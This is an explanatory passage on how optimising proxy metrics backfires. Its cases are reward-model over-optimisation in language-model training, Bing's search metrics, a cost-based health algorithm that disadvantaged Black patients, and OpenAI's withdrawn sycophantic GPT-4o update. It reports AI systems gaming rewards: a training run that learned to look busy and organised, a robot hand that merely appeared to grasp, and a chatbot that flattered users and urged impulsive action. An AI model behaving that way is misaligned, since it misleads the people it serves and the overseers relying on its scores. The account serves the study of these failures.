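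Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than expected. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

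Larger proxies and more training data led to higher peaks and less decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The language model's size barely affected where the peak came, although the researchers tried only two sizes. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early.

One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy chose among ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. When it chose among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model was itself unreliable on this riddle. The clean curves are averages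 over many questions, and they measure the drop in the gold model's score, which only roughly matches the drop in a person's approval.

### What later experiments found

Other researchers have since found the pattern with different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a list of grading criteria. A medical model's gold score on an unfamiliar set of questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

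*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which correctness was only one term in the reward. The reward stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The model had learned to earn reward by looking busy and well organised. The engineers could see this because they tracked correct answers separately.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

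$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy. Past a certain point, then, a policy that moves further away gains nothing unless there are more comparisons to guide it, and extra comparisons bring slow returns. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 11 per cent.

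A decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but ranks the answers correctly, so choosing by that proxy does no harm. It also cites work from 2025 that identified four patterns when a system selects among outputs by a proxy: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation finds.

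Developers can also collect new human judgements during training and use them to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score if the constants stayed the same throughout. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later work found repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

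New judgements can correct a proxy that no longer matches the judges' views, but they do not help when the judges are mistaken. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, because their gold model was right by definition. They mention an earlier experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by choosing between its attempts. The hand learned to look as though it was grasping the ball.

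## A search-engine fault that raised the metrics

The engineers behind Microsoft's Bing search engine have no gold model that defines a good search result, so they judge most changes by what users do next. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which a bug made Bing show very poor results to some users. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user rose by more than 30 per cent. Bing's two main long-term goals at the time were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. The short-term figures were not a sound guide to those goals, because following them would have meant making the results worse on purpose.

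### How a company learns from tests

A controlled experiment, or A/B test, randomly splits users into a control group, which keeps the existing version, and a treatment group, which gets the changed one. Because the assignment is random, a difference in behaviour too large to be luck must come from the change. The company decides whether to adopt the change based on an overall evaluation criterion, a numerical measure of the experiment's objective. This criterion has to be measurable within a week or two but also predict how well the company will meet its goals over years.

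This is a slower version of the learning cycle, in which employees propose the variants and the criterion serves as the objective. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on these tests, that Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year. Several hundred people on its relevance team are responsible for raising a single criterion by 2 per cent annually. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, so the company has good reason to trust tests over hunches. But a company that tests thousands of ideas against a bad criterion will also find ideas that raise the criterion without improving the product.

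### Why worse results brought in more money

People who need an answer usually reword their query when the first results are useless, and Bing counts each new wording as a distinct query. The advertisements also look more relevant next to the bad results, so people click on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

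Queries per user can rise because people bring more of their questions to Bing, or because each question takes more effort. To separate the two, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly count into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session begins with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes.

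Bing wants more users per month, but an experiment cannot measure this because the experimenters decide how many users go into each group. Kohavi and colleagues therefore leave the number of users out of the criterion. Wrong group sizes usually indicate a bug.

Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues made this a key component of Bing's criterion.

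Queries per session should usually fall as a search engine improves. The engineers would prefer to count queries per task, but it is hard to tell from a log where one task ends and another begins. Queries per session can also fall because people give up, so a fall is an improvement only if they found what they wanted.

The total can mislead. Suppose 100 people use a search engine for a month, and then a fault makes its results worse.

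| | Before the fault | With the fault | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Sessions per user | 5 | 4.9 | −2% |
| Queries per session | 2 | 2.25 | +12.5% |
| Total sessions | 500 | 490 | −2% |
| Total queries | 1,000 | 1,102.5 | +10.25% |

The total number of queries per user rises by about a tenth although people visit less often. At 2.25 queries per session, the total would drop below its old level only if sessions per user fell below 4.44, a loss of more than 11 per cent.

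### Making the results worse on purpose

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, report an experiment that deliberately worsened search results, as the bug had done by accident. For 47 days in early 2011, about half of 2.2 million users of a large search engine got results from an older, weaker ranking algorithm. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, identify the search engine as Bing.

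On the first day, the treatment group already made more distinct queries per session than the control group (3.66 compared with 3.57). The share of successful queries, those where the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds, fell just as quickly. But sessions per user rose in the treatment group for the first three days before starting to fall, and the difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Anyone who had judged the experiment by sessions per user after three days would have leaned towards the worse algorithm.

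The final effect on visits was small. People in the treatment group used the search engine on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 in the control group, a difference of a third of one per cent. Many people in the treatment group hardly noticed the change, because the top three results for most queries stayed the same.

Running a test for longer does not make sessions per user much more precise. For most measures, the margin of error shrinks as data accumulates, but the gap in sessions between heavy and light users widens about as fast as the data grows. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error in percentage terms barely shrank over a month, and they recommend putting more users into each test. Longer tests are still useful for catching delayed effects, and some effects last well beyond the test. Three months after one bug gave users a very bad experience, their behaviour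 had not fully recovered.

### Good revenue news with the opposite verdict

In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding to each one the first line of the text below it. No one acted on the idea for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. A few hours into the test, an automatic alert warned that revenue was too high. Such alerts usually mean that Bing has recorded the same revenue twice, or that a page is showing only ads because the rest has broken.

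This time the revenue gain was real: 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Repeated tests over a long period confirmed it, and key measures of users' experience did not get significantly worse. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call the change the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

No one could have distinguished the headline change from the bug by revenue alone. Revenue rose more with the bug, and an alert for unusually high revenue is only a reason to investigate. The deciding evidence was that the bug made search results obviously bad to anyone who looked at them, while after the headline change people kept visiting and using Bing much as before. If revenue was the objective, this evidence came from outside it. Bing's later criterion includes some of this evidence by weighing revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience.

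The conclusion about the headline is less certain than the one about the bug. A longer headline may help people understand what an advertiser is selling, or it may only make the advertisement harder to ignore, and either would raise revenue. The repeated tests make a large harm from the headline unlikely, but they could have missed a small one. Song and colleagues needed a very large experiment to detect a loss of a third of one per cent in active days, even though they knew the search results were worse.

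Bing also pays trained judges to rate pages. Craswell and Radlinski explain in *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that users may not notice a page is second-rate if it answers their question, whereas a judge can compare it with a better one. But a judge who sees the query "florida songs" can't tell whether the user wanted songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida. Only the user knows that, so Bing uses evidence from both judges and users.

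### What sessions per user leaves out

A session is a stand-in for a task. Someone who fails to find a train time in the morning and tries again after lunch has two sessions, and both count in the search engine's favour, whereas finding a complete answer the first time takes only one. This may partly explain why sessions rose in the first three days of Song and colleagues' experiment.

Using sessions per user as a measure also assumes that dissatisfied people will search less or go elsewhere. Bing's users could easily switch to a much larger rival, but Google's users may have been less inclined to leave. In 2024 a US court found that Google had monopoly power in general search. *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the court noted an internal study in which Google found that it could make its search results worse without losing revenue. The news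 site Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google ranking engineer Ryan Moulton objected to what courts had said about such work, writing that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse. Both could be true, since people might give up on some searches that earned Google nothing. Sessions per user might then reveal a problem that revenue does not.

People also return to things that do them little good, and a chatbot that flattered its users has scored better in A/B tests. Kohavi and colleagues recommend using customer lifetime value, a customer's total worth to a company over the years, to guide the choice of criterion. Sessions per user is a better proxy for that value than queries are. The experiment cannot show whether a company should want people to search more often, which is a question about goals.

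### How companies check their criteria now

Sigerson and colleagues held a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, but that experiments typically last between three days and three months. They also agreed that the effect of a change seldom reverses direction over time. In a Netflix study of 200 tests, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of them. Many platforms use the short-run version of the measure they care about, since more elaborate predictions often do no better.

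That is only partly reassuring about cases like Bing's, because it concerns one measure followed over time, whereas a change can keep raising queries throughout a test while it lowers visits. The experts also said that reversals do occur with changes to content quality, among other areas. Facebook turned off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube instead showed fewer "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

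The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few can show whether a short-term measure predicts the long-term one. Few platforms have many such experiments, and those they have are a biased sample because teams tend to end tests early when the effects are very large. A measure that predicted well in the past can also stop doing so once people optimize for it. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay.

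Netflix uses its past tests to choose between measures. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how its researchers used 123 of them to compare a new short-term measure with the one then in use. The new measure did better, and Netflix had since calculated it for 257 tests. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, deals with cases where the company can measure what it wants during the test, but only imprecisely. Companies call the measure they ultimately care about the north star. In one Netflix programme the north star is plays and the proxy is clicks, the same kind of signal that the news page used. Chou combines the estimated effects on each:

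$$Z = a \times \text{effect on clicks} + (1-a) \times \text{effect on plays}$$

Clicks respond more clearly to changes, but plays are closer to what Netflix wants, so the best weighting depends on the size of the test. With 5 million users in each group, which is typical for the programme, Chou puts 52 per cent of the weight on clicks. With 25 million, about 90 per cent goes on plays.

Chou's simulations also show that when a company relies on clicks alone as a proxy for plays, the risk of launching a useless change rises with the size of the test, unless clicks and plays always move together. A change that does nothing for plays will usually still have some effect on clicks, and a larger test is more likely to detect that effect. If the company uses plays as the criterion, the risk stays at 5 per cent.

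All these methods need a reliable estimate of how changes affect the north star, which is hard to get. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, points out that checking a proxy is circular, because the evidence for it is the slow, noisy measurement it was supposed to replace. The paper examines 69 candidate proxies in an archive of 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando. Only about a tenth of the variation in the measured effects on the north star came from real differences between experiments. Some experiments also counted for much more than others, so for a typical candidate the archive held about as much information as ten equally informative experiments.

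How well a proxy appears to work also depends on how it is checked. Provenzano picked proxies using some of the experiments, then calculated how much the north star would have gained if Zalando had used them to decide the others. The standard way of picking a proxy scored 0.249 when the decision and the measured gain were based on different customers, and 0.562 when they were based on the same ones. The second score is higher because a group that happens to contain a few big spenders raises both the proxy and the north star.

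## A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

A proxy can work well for a population as a whole and still fail one group within it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how American hospitals and insurers used predictions of patients' medical bills to decide who should get extra help. The predictions matched the actual bills about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted bills, so they had to be more ill to qualify for the same help.

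### How the programme chose its patients

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex health problems extra care, including dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Predicting benefit is hard because it requires estimating how the same person would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and buy software that predicts need.

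The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The training label, the recorded answer that a supervised model learns to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Primary care doctors received background information on other patients above the 55th percentile and decided whether the programme would help them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

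Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They could therefore compare each patient's score with that patient's spending and health in the following year.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
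| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score differed in cost by only 3 or 4 per cent, but at the threshold for automatic entry Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients' diabetes was worse by an amount that earlier research links to a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

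Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A Black patient's care cost on average $1,801 less per year than that of a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than that of a white patient with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for services such as inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) found a similar bias in models trained on spending in a nationally representative survey, so the problem was not limited to one hospital.

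### Why smaller prediction errors could not reveal the fault

Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year. The other struggles to get appointments and will cost $10,200. A model that uses only their illnesses predicts $11,100 for both, which is off by $900 each time. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $11,000, both get in. A more accurate model also uses last year's costs, which were lower for the second patient, and predicts both bills exactly. The second patient no longer qualifies, because their predicted cost is now $10,200.

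In this example, the model becomes unfair by getting better at predicting cost. It needs no information about race, because past spending already reflects unequal access to care. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the hospital study's data to train simple and complex models to predict cost, then tested how well they identified people who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It concluded that when only a proxy label such as cost is available, leaving out some inputs can make a model both fairer and better at finding sick people.

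Checking the errors separately for each race would not have exposed the problem either, because the cost predictions passed that test. An independent evaluation would also have missed it if it judged accuracy by how well the algorithm predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

The outside evidence came from medical records, where diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings gave the researchers a measure of health that did not depend on the cost of care. The hospital already held these records, but it had to link them to the scores before anyone could see the pattern.

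A count of diagnosed illnesses is itself a proxy, because people who seldom see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that a model trained on diabetes diagnoses may underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. If the same gap in diagnosis existed here, the count would understate the disparity. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, though a patient still has to get the test.

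The programme may also have changed the measure used to select its patients. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed data released with the study and found that cost misclassified patients' needs at different rates depending on whether they were in the programme. One likely reason is that patients under closer supervision receive more care, and so cost more, even when they are no sicker. A model that used those later bills could score the same patients highly again because of the extra care they had received.

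Doctors also had outside evidence, because they knew their patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the people who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses from each score band would have given 26.9 per cent. Enrolment also depended on factors besides doctors' choices, such as where a patient lived and whether their insurance had lapsed.

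### Three labels and three groups of patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method for each and leaving out race. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, which covers emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up during the year.

They tested the models on the third of the data they had kept out of training. For the patients in the top 3 per cent of each model's scores, the table gives their share of each outcome and the share of them who were Black.

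| Training label | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was the best at predicting the outcome it was trained on. All three also predicted the other outcomes reasonably well, and the best and worst models differed by no more than 4.4 percentage points on any outcome. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the third. A developer comparing the models by accuracy would first have to decide which outcome mattered, and could not make that decision from the accuracy figures.

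In a separate calculation, which produced the study's best-known figures, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of patients above the threshold who were Black from 17.7 per cent with the original software to 46.5 per cent.

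The simulation's 46.5 per cent is much higher than the 26.7 per cent that the illness model selected, partly because the simulation added only Black patients and removed only white ones, leaving out sick white patients below the threshold. It also used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict. The rise therefore shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital that changed its label should not expect the same result.

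### Who should get the help

Cost generally tracks need, because sick people receive more care, but it does so less reliably for people who have trouble getting care. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) says that poorer, rural and less educated patients face the same problem.

The goal question is whether need should decide who gets a place. Suppose three people could take the last place. Ann has seven chronic illnesses, but specialists already see her every week, and the programme would spare her one day in hospital. Ben has four illnesses and often runs out of medicine, and the programme would spare him five days on an ordinary ward. Carl has three illnesses, and the programme would spare him two days in intensive care, which cost more than Ben's five days. Ann should get the place if the aim is to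 help the sickest person, Ben if it is to prevent the most days in hospital, and Carl if it is to save the most money.

The three labels in the experiment count a patient's expected bills or illnesses, including those that no nurse could prevent, so none of them measures what the programme would change. To estimate the benefit, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally after assigning some places at random. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes "label choice bias", the fault in the cost algorithm, from "omitted payoffs bias", where the prediction leaves out things that people care about. Predicting illness instead of cost addresses the first bias but can leave the second.

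The programme was meant at least partly to save money, so its makers had some reason to predict cost. But total cost is a doubtful label even for that purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes do not reduce spending overall. The programmes mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about money might therefore do better to predict avoidable cost, which in the experiment would also have raised the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

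*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers use cost as a stand-in for need, while others want to find expensive patients. A model that predicts cost well does what the second group wants, but it may fail developers who were trying to measure need. The training record would be identical in both cases, as with the two designers who wrote the same reward.

Coots and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge an algorithm by its effects on people, such as the years of life it adds. They compared two simple models for deciding whom to screen for diabetes. Adding race made the predictions substantially more accurate, but the estimated benefit to patients rose by only 0.2 per cent. The advice stayed the same for 94 per cent of people, and most of the others were so close to the threshold that screening made little difference to them. Measuring benefit is closer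 to a health system's goals than measuring prediction error, but someone still has to decide how much each benefit is worth, and whether a smaller total benefit is acceptable if it reaches people who have had less care in the past.

### What developers, hospitals and regulators did next

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Because the new label included health, the number of illnesses was no longer a fully independent check on the model, and blood tests would have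 been a stronger one.

Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, made the algorithm, Senator Ron Wyden (2024) told the Senate hearing. In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the product, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that UnitedHealth defended the product.

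Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* criticises the new label as a technical fix that ignores the structural causes of unequal care. The study does discuss those causes, but a better label will not give patients transport to the clinic or a doctor they trust. It can only change who gets a place in the programme, which is still worthwhile for patients whose low bills have kept them out.

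More than four years after the study, Obermeyer told the Senate that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied were still in use. According to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*, he said at the hearing that it was unclear whether Optum's was still on sale. He also complained that many developers claimed their products predicted "health needs" when they predicted cost. A hospital that believes such a claim has no reason to ask whether cost is a good proxy. Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes such as Medicare pay only for algorithms whose developers state what they predict, and that evaluators test the predictions on independent data. He compared this with drug regulation, which requires a company to name the outcome its drug should improve and test whether it does.

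A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have since moved away from tools that use race as an input, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Removing race would not have fixed the cost algorithm, which never used it. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a later guide by Obermeyer and others, who found that algorithms aimed at the wrong target were "far more common" than the other kind of bias they describe. They add that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs are, and that race might even be a useful input if the target is right.

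Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, argues that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect such problems, while US federal requirements are narrowing. He advises health-system leaders, who decide what to buy, and provides a checklist for auditing a product before purchase and sample contract clauses that require openness from the seller.

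Testing candidate labels has also become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, presents a method called AEquity and applies it to the same three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness). AEquity needed only 1,024 patients' records, about 3 per cent of those available, to identify the label that produced the least bias. A hospital could run such a test before training a full model, but the method compares only the labels it is given, so it cannot consider how much patients benefit from the programme if nobody has measured that.

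## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it before release had liked it. Users' ratings of a chatbot are a less independent check than the blood tests in the hospital study, because an answer may change a user's mind before the user rates it.

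### Several rewards in one score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it on ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then applies reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the finished model.

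The April update changed how feedback was used, what ChatGPT remembered about its users and how fresh its data was. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up. Let P be an answer's score from the primary signal, U its score from users' approval, and w the weight on approval:

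$$R = (1-w)P + wU$$

Suppose a candid reply has P = 0.8 and U = 0.6, and a flattering one has P = 0.5 and U = 0.8. The candid reply then leads by

$$0.3(1-w) - 0.2w = 0.3 - 0.5w$$

If w starts at zero and three changes each add 0.25 to it, the candid reply stays ahead by 0.175 after any one change and by 0.05 after any two. After all three, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.075, and training moves the model towards flattery. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would not have detected this reversal.

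### Good results and a few doubtful testers

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to test areas such as maths, coding and personality. It also ran safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, and had experienced staff talk to the model in sessions it called "vibe checks". Finally, it ran an A/B test on a small number of users, comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

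The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users, who preferred the answers from one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

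Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in the test sessions, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, the company was warned and gave more weight to users' reactions. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

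### A written rule that no launch test covered

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is its published standard for how its models should behave. The version dated 11 April, two weeks before the launch, already had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A reply that praises the poem without mentioning the pattern breaks the rule. Under the same section, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it.

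An engineer can easily test that last requirement by asking each factual question twice, once with the user's own wrong opinion attached, and counting how often the answer changes. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

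The fault was therefore in the proxy. OpenAI could see that the update had failed without changing its view of flattery, because it had set its standard before it saw the results. The testers' judgments were closer to that standard than the metrics were, since OpenAI chose people who knew the *Model Spec* well and asked them how the model felt to use.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

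OpenAI says that over the weekend it monitored early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback". It does not separate the thumbs ratings from the public complaints, so this case is a less clear test of Schaul's claim than Bing's bug. The same kind of ratings that had favoured the update may have helped to expose its problems once many more people were using it.

Returning to an earlier version only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, released in late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the restored version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

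### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to improve its tests of whether models follow the *Model Spec*, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

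OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

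These figures come from OpenAI, which called the A/B results preliminary. The sycophancy score is now part of the training objective, so a model could learn to avoid flattery the scorer detects while keeping subtler kinds. The system card does not specify whether the scorer used in training also produced the test results. If it did, the improvement is better evidence that the model learned to score well than that the score is a good proxy for sycophancy.

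Later releases had mixed results on related problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers falling short of OpenAI's standards for people in distress. OpenAI reports that the next version of the everyday model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October one on mental health and emotional reliance. The company was now measuring performance in these areas before launch and publishing the results, but it released the model despite the small decline.

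Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Whether approval was to blame

OpenAI said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". According to a mathematical analysis, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the model's highest-scoring answers before training. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers to a question are flattering, including 10 of the 25 with the highest scores. If the model learned to give only answers like those 25, it would flatter 40 per cent of the time, up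 from 20.

It is less clear whether real preference data meet this condition. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between pairs of answers for a general preference for agreement. It found that the preference depended on the user's claim. People often favoured a validating answer when the claim was valid, which is not a fault. A model trained on such data may still learn to agree with users instead of being right, because the two earn the same reward if most users in the data are right.

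*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. On questions with objective answers, preference training reduced sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but raised it by 3.3 percentage points in OLMo 3. Preference training was also not the main source of sycophancy on measures of agreement with opinions and social flattery.

Engineers also cannot rely on reading the data to find the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference data that made a model more sycophantic even though the data contained no blatant examples of sycophancy. Agreement was about as rare in the preferred answers (5.93 per cent) as in the rejected ones (6.41 per cent).

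Training on preferences therefore does not inevitably produce flattery. But an outside judge comparing two answers to someone else's question is in a different position from a ChatGPT user rating advice about her own plans, so the studies of open models do not rule out users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a cause. OpenAI names these ratings as one of several likely causes but has not published a test that isolates their effect.

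### Eleven models and 2,405 people

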